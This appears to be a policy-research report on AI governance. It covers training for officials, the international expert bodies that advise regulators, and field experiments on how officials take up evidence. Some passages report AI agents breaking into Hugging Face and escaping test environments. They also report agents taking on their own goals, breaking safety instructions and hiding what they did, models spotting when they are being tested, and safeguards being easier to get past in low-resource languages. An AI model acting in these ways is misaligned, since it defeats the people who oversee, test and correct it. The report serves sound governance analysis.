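On Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, AI Safety Asia requested $60,000 for a ministerial session at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, two or three follow-up calls and a short private memo. The budget was $30,000 for staff, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overheads. The session was to last 55 minutes and cover how Asian governments should work together in an AI crisis. The total is less than half of what the Horizon Institute pays a standard fellow for a year. However, it would have paid for a meeting of senior people rather than a course, so it isn't a measure of what it costs to train an official.

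The request sets more ambitious targets for results than most training programmes do. It defines success as governments or institutions helping to design three or four concrete proposals, with at least one backed by a senior decision-maker. An outsider could check these measures of behaviour, but they were set before the event and are not evidence that it worked.

### How much of the teaching concerns frontier AI

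A course is relevant to frontier risk if it covers dangerous capabilities, loss of control or model evaluation. UNESCO's European programme contains some such material, mostly outside its three main case studies. None of those is about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, though the chatbot in one of them might well run on a frontier model.

UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a book of essays from the project, gives a rough measure of what the project covered. Three of its eight chapters are about regulatory sandboxes and two are about coordination between authorities. One chapter, 18 pages out of about 150, covers AI incidents and "red lines" that AI should never cross. Its author works for The Future Society, one of the three groups that told EU leaders the AI Act depends too much on what developers declare about themselves.

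Another chapter, by Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, applies to frontier models but isn't only about them. Zandermann argues that supervisors can't inspect AI as they would an aircraft, because its behaviour emerges from training and changes with use. Zandermann proposes that they watch what systems do, keep a library of past failures and corrections, and set up early warnings. An authority with few resources could begin by naming one person to lead oversight and starting the library. This would cost little, but the chapter is only a proposal.

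The podcast is the part of the project that comes closest to covering frontier AI. Three of the six episodes UNESCO released, which make up about half of the podcast's three hours, cover red-teaming, evaluation methods and safety benchmarks. An official could learn from them what to ask about a test, but not how to run one.

This balance is reasonable for the people UNESCO was teaching. National authorities deal mostly with how organisations use AI, so an inspector in The Hague is more likely to encounter a faulty benefits algorithm than a model that has escaped its test environment. The EU AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

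The share is smaller still in other programmes. ReSPA's *Learning corner* lists six modules in the online course from UNESCO and Oxford: the foundations of digital transformation; data; human rights and ethics; trustworthy governance; service design; and leadership. The course's practical exercises use chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2026, a UN training centre in the Asia-Pacific region gave a three-day course in Manila that combined trustworthy AI with practice in writing prompts, according to APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*. A teacher from a technical institute doesn't guarantee technical content. IPOS International's *MFA x JSPP21 2025* reports that when Singapore and Japan trained officials from other countries, a researcher from an AI safety institute helped lead the session on emerging AI and intellectual property.

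AI Safety Asia's session for parliamentarians has a larger share of frontier-risk content than any of these, since two of its four aims touch on the subject. But the whole session lasts three and a quarter hours, so those two aims may get less than two hours of teaching.

The table shows the kind of evidence each organiser has offered. All of it comes from those who ran or paid for the training.

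| Programme | Evidence offered | Kirkpatrick level reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO's European programme | Feedback from participants | Reaction, and learning as judged by the learners |
| AI Safety Asia's parliamentary session | A plan and timetable | None |
| ITU's four-day workshop in Delhi, also supported by Japan | 76 participants from six countries | None |
| Singapore and Japan's course | Praise from an official from Tonga | Reaction |
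| Government AI Campus, which aims to train a million public servants online | Officials' own stories of changes at work | Behaviour, but in cases the organiser chose |

The attendance figure comes from ITU and the stories from Apolitical (2025), the company behind the Campus. Stories like these can show that a course sometimes leads to change, but not how often, because the brochure is unlikely to include officials who did nothing different afterwards.

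### Two accounts of capacity in lower-income countries

Okolo and Raji review the AI strategies, draft laws and declarations of what they call the Global Majority, meaning economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. By July 2025 about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. Some 38 of the continent's 55 countries had data protection laws that cover automated processing, which Okolo and Raji consider too narrow to regulate AI. They link weak capacity to poor schooling, emigration of researchers and lack of infrastructure. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

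The chapter has no section on method, so readers cannot tell how Okolo and Raji chose their documents. It is a good guide to which governments have put something in writing, but a much weaker guide to whether anyone in those governments can apply it. Okolo and Raji also praise AI Safety Asia for giving civil servants the fundamental knowledge they need to make policy. This judgement isn't independent, because Okolo had co-written a report for the Brookings Institution and AI Safety Asia, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), and AI Safety Asia's roundtables helped to shape the report's recommendations.

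Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a more systematic study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Researchers used public evidence to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether developers must report incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. On coordination, for example, a country leaves the bottom tier if it has a lead body for AI, a regulator with legal powers over AI, or a national safety institute. The top tier requires all three, plus written responsibilities, joint action between departments, and recent records of meetings, guidance or enforcement.

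Countries did best on institutions and worst on practical work. Fewer than 40% (at most nine countries) had stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. High-income countries were well ahead overall, while the upper-middle-income and poorest groups were at a similar level.

That last finding is fragile. The poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and its result for technical safety is based on 12 judgements, four for each country. India has a large AI industry and hosted the 2026 summit, so its results are a poor guide to a country like Bhutan. Qiao and colleagues warn against applying the results to countries they did not study, and note that a "no" may only mean that they found no public evidence.

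The index also treats training as a sign of readiness. Its 130 facts include whether a country trains its civil servants in AI and whether it helps other countries build capacity. A government can therefore get a "yes" for holding a course even if nobody learned anything from it. The writing group also had an interest in the results, since its members worked at Chinese institutions and China was one of the countries assessed. The group published no overall scores or rankings, which limits the scope for favouritism.

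### Whose priorities

Okolo and Raji object that Western governments and companies set the terms of AI governance and leave other countries to fit in. The African Union's AI strategy, for instance, emphasises electronic waste, data centres' water use, and the erosion of African knowledge and identity, while the EU's AI Act sorts risks differently. A trainer whose slides cover the Act may never mention the dangers in the host government's own strategy. Okolo and Raji want more training, but run through local universities, think tanks and regional centres.

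The programme records suggest that donors tend to teach what they already do. Japan paid for lessons on telecoms standards. UNDP (2025) reports that more than 30 civil servants from 12 countries went to Seoul to see how South Korea uses AI. UNESCO's courses for Egyptian officials were closely tied to a report based on UNESCO's own readiness method, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026).

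Donors can also write the plan that training is supposed to serve. In February 2025, ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, published a roadmap for responsible AI (ASEAN, 2025) that DAI, a contractor, had produced at the request of the American aid agency USAID. Its first pillar is skills and capacity building. The US government closed USAID a few months later, so if the region had counted on the agency to pay for the training, it would have had to find another funder.

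These donors are mostly not promoting frontier risk as a topic, and some officials want the practical lessons that dominate the courses. The Philippine Senate asked for the Manila training, including the material on prompts. In Bhutan, a government survey drew 2,757 responses from civil servants in 54 agencies. About 27% used AI frequently and 41% occasionally, and the findings pointed to an urgent need for training, according to The Star's *AI skills gap in Bhutan’s civil service shows urgent training need* (2025). A government in that position has good reason to start by teaching safe everyday use.

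The case for teaching frontier risk anyway is that a country can be harmed by a model it didn't build. AI Safety Asia's funding request cites fraud with faked voices or video, faster cyber-attacks and damage to critical infrastructure, all of which can cross borders before governments have agreed whom to contact. Qiao and colleagues likewise argue that no single country can easily handle such risks from detection to response. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in operating systems that banks use everywhere, which supports this point.

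This is a strong argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that every authority needs model evaluators. A bank supervisor in Thimphu can't make Anthropic hand over test results and probably couldn't hire someone to interpret them. But the supervisor can tell banks to repair software faster, require them to report attacks, and find out which foreign institute to ask whether a warning is serious. Officials could learn much of this in a few days, and it would also help against risks unrelated to frontier AI.

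It would also be fairly easy to test. Qiao and colleagues propose judging capacity building by whether people keep using, maintaining and updating the tools they were given. Six months after a course, a donor could send trained and untrained supervisors the same mock warning about a new model, and compare whom they called and what they told their banks to do.

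## International expert bodies on AI: what their records show

A supervisor who has taken a good course may know what to ask about a new model but have nobody to ask. Four international bodies might help: the International AI Safety Report, a UN scientific panel, a network of technical institutes, and the Scientific Panel that advises the EU's AI Office. Only the EU panel has a formal role in enforcing a law.

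| Body | Who chooses the experts | What happens when they disagree | How a regulator gets the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The text sets out the competing views | By reading it |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | The panel publishes a "broad consensus" | By reading it, or through its government at a yearly UN meeting |
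| Network of technical institutes | Member governments | Institutes run the same test and compare results | Through its own country's institute, or by reading the results |
| EU Scientific Panel | The European Commission, after an open call | Members vote | By asking the AI Office for the panel's help, if it is in the EU |

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, chairs the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and over 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

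The International AI Safety Report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and which safeguards exist. Its writers have the final say over the text and recommend no policies. Where experts disagree, the report describes their positions. The 2025 edition, for example, recorded three views on whether people might lose control of advanced AI: some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. An official who reads this learns that the question is open but still has to decide what to do.

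Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session held that February on the report. The panel included Singapore's digital minister and the director of Britain's institute. Asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that can work alone for long periods. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio had warned about the right kind of system, but a regulator could not have learned from any summary of published research which company's test environment was weak.

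### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. It may not prescribe policy. Its 40 members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

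According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected. The Inquirer quotes a speaker who said the Trump administration would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The speaker also called the selection "nontransparent".

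The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has produced three documents so far. It published the first, a preliminary report, in July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva a few days later. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

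The panel's second document, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, is probably the most useful to a regulator. The panel published it on 21 September, about two months after the break-in. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts' immediate explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. They also gave a graver explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

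An official who accepts the first explanation would ask a developer how it isolates its test computers from the internet. One who takes the second seriously would also ask how the developer checks whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

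The third document, from November, concerns AI capacity in countries that don't build frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's main message, that such countries can adapt open models or build narrow systems. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* mentions a finding that matters more for safety, that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A regulator in such a country therefore can't assume that a safety test in English applies at home.

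The panel works quickly for a body of its kind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers. The AI panel's findings need no UN approval, which saves time and removes one source of political pressure. But Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version".

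Critics doubt that the panel is as independent as it appears. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the report contains no declarations of members' interests. The General Assembly's resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures. The report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Tucker and colleagues say that the missing details are not evidence of capture, but outsiders can't check for capture without them.

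They also object to how the panel handles disagreement. The panel says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, yet its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which findings all 40 members accept and which several of them dispute. An official with no other expert to consult needs that information, because a finding that a third of the panel rejected would deserve less weight than a unanimous one.

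The resolution gives individual regulators no way to ask the panel questions. The panel's formal audience is the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where most attendees are unlikely to be regulators. The briefs are public, so a bank supervisor, for example, can download them.

### The network of technical institutes

Unlike the two writing bodies, technical institutes can run the models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety" and describes the work more accurately, since most of the members' joint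 work is on how to measure models.

They have published the results of three joint tests:

- In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented facts and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- The second exercise covered two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' rules. How well the safeguards held up varied with the language and the kind of harm. So did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers, compared with human graders.
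- The third dealt with agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. The participants said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, and cared less about how the models scored.

The first result gives regulators reason to be cautious about any single score, including a developer's 98%, because two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model if they set up the test slightly differently. The exercises are much less help to an official who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous. They used public benchmarks and mostly models that anyone could download, and none examined a developer's most advanced unreleased model.

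Countries without an institute can read the reports and copy the methods. A government that wants to test a chatbot in its own language could follow the second exercise almost step by step if it has a few engineers and some native speakers to check translations. The network has no procedure for outside requests, so the government can't order a test from it. It may be able to join the network, however. Australia was a founding member a year before it announced its own institute.

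Other governments have proposed stronger bodies. According to Uuk, Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, to create an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Neither body exists yet, though either might one day answer questions from regulators in countries such as Bhutan.

### The EU Scientific Panel

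The EU's panel is the only one of the four whose advice can start a legal process. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the European Commission to appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country should have one to three experts on the panel, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission appointed the full 60 on 1 June 2026. According to the nationalities on its list, 49 come from those countries and 11 from elsewhere, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States.

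The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than the UN's. During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare anything that might reasonably look like a conflict, including the interests of close family, and update the declaration when circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

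Some connections to industry remain, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked with the companies that make them. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers before release. The regulation sets no waiting period between industry work and a member's term, either before or after it. But members' declarations are public, so critics can find such links, and the Commission must consider conflicts of interest before assigning a member a task.

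Most of the panel's work begins when the AI Office asks for it. For each task, the Commission appoints and pays a rapporteur, who leads the work, and up to two contributors. They might advise on how to evaluate a model, or on whether it belongs in the Act's strictest category, "systemic risk". The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

If the rapporteur needs confidential information from a developer, one-third of the panel (20 members) must agree to request it. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves, the Commission can demand the documents. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, so the 60-member panel may end up relying on three members' interpretation of a developer's test results.

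National authorities can also ask the panel for help, and few of them are likely to employ model evaluators of their own. An authority explains to the AI Office why it needs the panel, and the Office decides within two weeks, based partly on the experts' workload and whether other countries need them. If the Office approves the request, the authority gets a rapporteur and two contributors. For a small EU regulator with a difficult case, this is the most practical arrangement any of the four bodies offers. The Commission's reports on the panel's first months do not mention any authority using it.

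### From a suspicion to the AI Office's answer

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. The process has five steps:

1. Members need reason to suspect one of two things, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*: that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for anyone to ask.
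2. They write down the facts, their reasons and a contact at the developer.
3. A majority of the whole panel, 31 of the 60, must approve the alert.
4. The panel sends it through a secure channel. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it, but the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information.
5. The Office either closes the alert or acts on it. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to reduce the risk. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on these measures.

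Suppose three members test a newly released model and find that it will help an amateur break into hospital computers. They persuade 28 colleagues, and the panel sends an alert. If the alert is complete, the Office must make a decision within two weeks.

The design has some weak points. The Office must give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request or the panel's request for information, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain closing an alert. Members are paid for tasks the Office has requested, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. Sixty people with different specialties may also struggle to reach a majority quickly. The panel can adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who don't reply count as agreeing, and this would help if it covers alerts.

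In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of scientific experts to monitor AI models for a year, until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the experts until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send alerts.

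The panel does not seem to have issued an alert since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work to that point and mentions no alert. The regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish, so the panel may have issued one confidentially.

An alert also matters less now than it would have in 2025, because the AI Office can open an inquiry without one. It still lets outsiders make the Office consider a risk that it has missed or would prefer to leave alone, which could be important if the Office came under political pressure to be lenient with a developer.

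The panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. It did so after a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. Panel members first met in person on 23 November and discussed where to begin their own work, including on hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

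An expert panel could agree unanimously that a model's escape during testing is dangerous, but lawyers and eventually judges will decide whether the AI Act covers it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether it does.

### Do AI experts form an epistemic community?

According to Haas's theory, experts have most influence when they share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The first argument that AI experts share these is that they are closely connected. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU's. Five of the EU panel's 60 members work or used to work at one research centre in Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. He also led the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries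 with two Chinese colleagues. Bengio and two other members of the EU panel, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This looks like the last step in Haas's sequence, in which members of a community take posts that let them make their ideas part of an office's routines.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear proof of a danger may act too late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a common research agenda, with sections on evaluating systems, verifying that they work as specified, and assessing the risk of losing control. Some agreement also crosses the main geopolitical divide. In a paper whose contributors include people at Huawei,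 Alibaba and Baidu as well as European safety researchers, Qiao and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting limits in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down, all of which many Western evaluators would support.

Those who see rival camps can reply that this evidence comes from people chosen for similar interests. The EU looked for specialists in evaluation, systemic risk and cybersecurity, so their shared vocabulary isn't surprising. AI researchers as a whole are much more divided. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. The events of 2026 may have changed some minds, but a split that wide is hard to reconcile with a shared belief about causes.

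The divisions show up under each of Haas's headings.

Nearly everyone involved wants to protect the public, but they disagree about whom to protect first. Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel puts frontier AI and catastrophe ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems produce. They suspect this order reflects the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. In 2023, Deborah Raji made a similar complaint about Washington's fellows.

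The UN panel's two explanations of the Hugging Face break-in reflect a real dispute about its cause. If the main cause was poor security, better engineering should prevent another break-in, but if training gives agents goals of their own, good security only delays the problem. Qiao and colleagues take a middle position. They consider misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing dangers, and say that nobody yet understands well what would trigger a catastrophic loss of control.

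The expert bodies agree least on tests of validity, which is a serious problem for regulators, who need to know what counts as proof. The UN panel calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and warns that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The network of institutes is still working out how to get the same result twice. Everyone seems to accept that developers shouldn't assess their own models, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel relies heavily on developers' benchmark scores.

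Agreement on policy is harder to judge, because neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report is allowed to recommend policies. The ban could conceal either agreement or disagreement among the UN panel's members. Tucker and colleagues think the preliminary report undervalues laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. Nicolas Moës, the EU panel's vice-chair, has led The Future Society, which wants the AI Act enforced in full. The two roles are compatible, but critics of the Act could reasonably ask whether the EU panel's leaders are neutral about it.

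On this evidence, AI experts as a whole are not an epistemic community, but the smaller group who evaluate frontier models and study loss of control comes fairly close. Its members share a concern, a rough account of how a disaster could happen and a policy of testing models before release, and they meet often. They lack a settled test of validity. They could still be influential by Mai'a Cross's standards of cohesion, and their seats on the EU panel suggest that they already are.

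The UN panel has a different mix of members, including specialists in farming, language, child safety and journalism, and shares only Bengio with the EU's panel. Its agreement with the evaluators about a danger is therefore stronger evidence for a regulator than another report from the evaluators, though Bengio's leading role in both panels makes it less independent than it could be. A confidential survey asking both panels the same questions about causes, evidence and policy would be an inexpensive way to find out how much they agree. Repeating it after the next major incident would show whether members change their beliefs when the evidence changes, as Haas thought a true epistemic community would.

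### Citation and influence

The AI Office's letter to OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest case of an official body using these experts' work. It counts as behaviour on Kirkpatrick's scale, because the Office changed or added questions after hearing from the panel. It is less certain how much difference the panel made. The AI Office had already used its new powers in August to demand information about security and safety, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, and any competent official would have asked how many models had escaped. The panel's help would show in the more detailed questions, such as what exactly counts as a breach of containment. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing its draft from before the panel's suggestions alongside the final letter.

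In California, an expert group that Governor Newsom convened drew on the International AI Safety Report in its own report of June 2025, and SB 53 refers to the group's work in its opening findings. But Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had introduced a stricter bill on frontier AI in early 2024, before even the interim edition of the international report appeared. The international report can therefore at most have affected the law's form or made it easier to pass.

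Timing can also be misleading evidence of influence. The EU panel held its special meeting on loss of control 18 days after the UN panel's brief on the same subject. The brief may have prompted the meeting, but so may the break-in, which worried both panels. Bengio could also have raised the matter in Brussels without any UN document. A shared phrase or a footnote doesn't show which of these happened. Better evidence would be minutes showing that a regulator changed its plans because of a panel's findings.

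The UN panel and the network of institutes have had even less documented effect on regulation so far. Governments heard the panel's report in Geneva, and the institutes have presumably used what they learned from one another in their own tests, but neither record includes a rule, guidance or an enforcement decision that cites their findings as a reason. The panel is less than a year old, and rules usually take longer than that to write. The network has had two years, but most of its members have no power to make rules.

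## Controlled experiments: when officials take up technical evidence

The EU's expert panel suggested questions to the AI Office, but outsiders cannot see what the Office would have asked without those suggestions. Experiments can get round this problem. Researchers give information or training to a randomly selected part of a large group of officials, then compare what those officials and the rest do afterwards. Because the selection is random, any difference probably comes from the help and not from keen officials having sought it out. Only a few of these experiments concern AI, and none of those studied regulators of frontier developers.

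### Getting legislators to open an email about AI

The closest experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how the researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator got one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only introduced the think tank. The messages also differed in whether they stressed economic and international competition or social and ethical effects.

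Every email invited the legislator to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff counted who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised this engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information did about as well. Legislators responded equally to economic and ethical themes, regardless of party.

The 30% is a relative increase, such as from 10 clicks per hundred emails to 13, or from 1 to 1.3. A click shows only that someone was interested, although Schiff and Schiff call the stories persuasive. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies, so a story that attracts clicks may still fail to persuade.

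American state legislatures range from those that meet for only a month a year to those with large full-time staffs, and the better-resourced ones engaged much more. Legislators in states without any AI laws were also more likely to respond. Inexperience seems to make officials curious, but they need staff with time to read the message. An authority with neither experience nor staff is therefore hard to reach by email, even with a good fact sheet.

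### Briefings and researchers on call

A conversation takes more effort from an official than an email does, and it can change positions on real bills. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran field experiments in a Southern state legislature while working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. In one experiment, described in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills picked at random. He could then compare roughly 300 briefed pairs of legislator and bill with 900 unbriefed ones, so a legislator's habit of supporting everything, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of the briefing. Legislators did respond to what he told them, but he came from a caucus they had joined, which is a friendlier source than most regulators have.

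The Research-to-Policy Collaboration finds researchers who can answer questions from US congressional offices. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers or analysis on children and young people. Max Crowley and colleagues then tested the programme in a randomised trial, published in 2021, and found that offices that received this help used more research in the bills they introduced.

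Some of the same researchers also tried a cheaper method, sending research fact sheets to state legislators. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports that legislators who received them wrote 24% more social media posts containing research language.

Bills and posts are records of what officials do, so they are better evidence of uptake than a satisfaction survey. However, an office can cite a study to defend a position it already held, and counting research language cannot distinguish that office from one that changed its bill because of the study.

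### From 881 invitations to 34 changed policies

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Brazil that followed officials through to a decision. The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities at a 2016 convention for mayors about to begin a term. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a template letter, reported what several studies had found, and took questions. Mayors left with a printed summary.

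Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited called the town halls. They reached someone in 81% of the towns and asked mayors and tax staff whether the town sent reminders.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than those who did not. Comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the chance that a town used reminders by 10.3 percentage points. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of towns used them.

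Applied to the 881 invitations, these figures give:

| Step | Towns | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor invited | 881 | 100% |
| Mayor attended | 334 | 38% |
| Town used reminders because the mayor attended | about 34 | about 4% |

The estimated effect of attending in the last row is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, or about 0 to 69 towns.

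An organiser who telephoned all 334 attending towns, but had no comparison group, would have found about 140 that sent reminders and could have credited the session with all of them. If the attending towns were otherwise typical, about 106 would have sent reminders anyway, so that count would have greatly overstated the session's effect.

The effect on tax revenue would be smaller still. The instructor gave 12% as the main estimate of what letters add. If each of the 34 towns gained that much, the average gain across all 881 would be about 0.5%. This figure is a calculation rather than a finding, because Hjort and colleagues could not observe tax compliance. The invited mayors had also already chosen to travel to Brasília, which only 45% of mayors of towns that size did.

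Still, a 45-minute talk that changes policy in 34 towns is worth the time. The result also suggests that some mayors had failed to use a helpful policy simply because they lacked information about it. What they learned seems to have spread. More than a year later, tax officials in the attending mayors' towns held more accurate beliefs about the letters, although the researchers had invited only the mayors. This is encouraging for a small regulator that can send just one person on a course.

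It is less clear that the research itself persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence, from the same organisers, might have worked as well. The difference hardly matters for reminder letters, but a regulator that follows advice about AI without understanding the reasons will have trouble when a new model makes the advice out of date.

### When the office already has the evidence

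Some offices do not act even on their own results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to letters and other messages. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence barely predicted which changes they adopted. It mattered more whether the trial had changed an existing message or introduced a new one.

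This follow-up was not an experiment, since nobody assigned cities to one kind of message or the other, but the explanation, organisational inertia, is plausible. A better sentence in the annual tax letter stays there until someone removes it, whereas a new letter needs someone to send it each year. A regulator that learns a good question about monitoring software would probably do best to add that question to the standard request it already sends to developers, because a separate guidance note is easier to forget.

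### How far officials change their minds

Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on beliefs with 764 officials, most of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Participants used a tablet to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their town. They could then use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to buy the result of a real study. Almost all were willing to pay something, and the average offer was worth about $36. The researchers had given them the tickets, so the offers do not show what a town would pay.

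After seeing a first study, officials moved on average a little over a third of the way from their own estimate towards its result. The average conceals a lot of variation:

- 28% did not change their estimate;
- 43% moved part of the way;
- 13% went past the study's result;
- 15% moved in the opposite direction.

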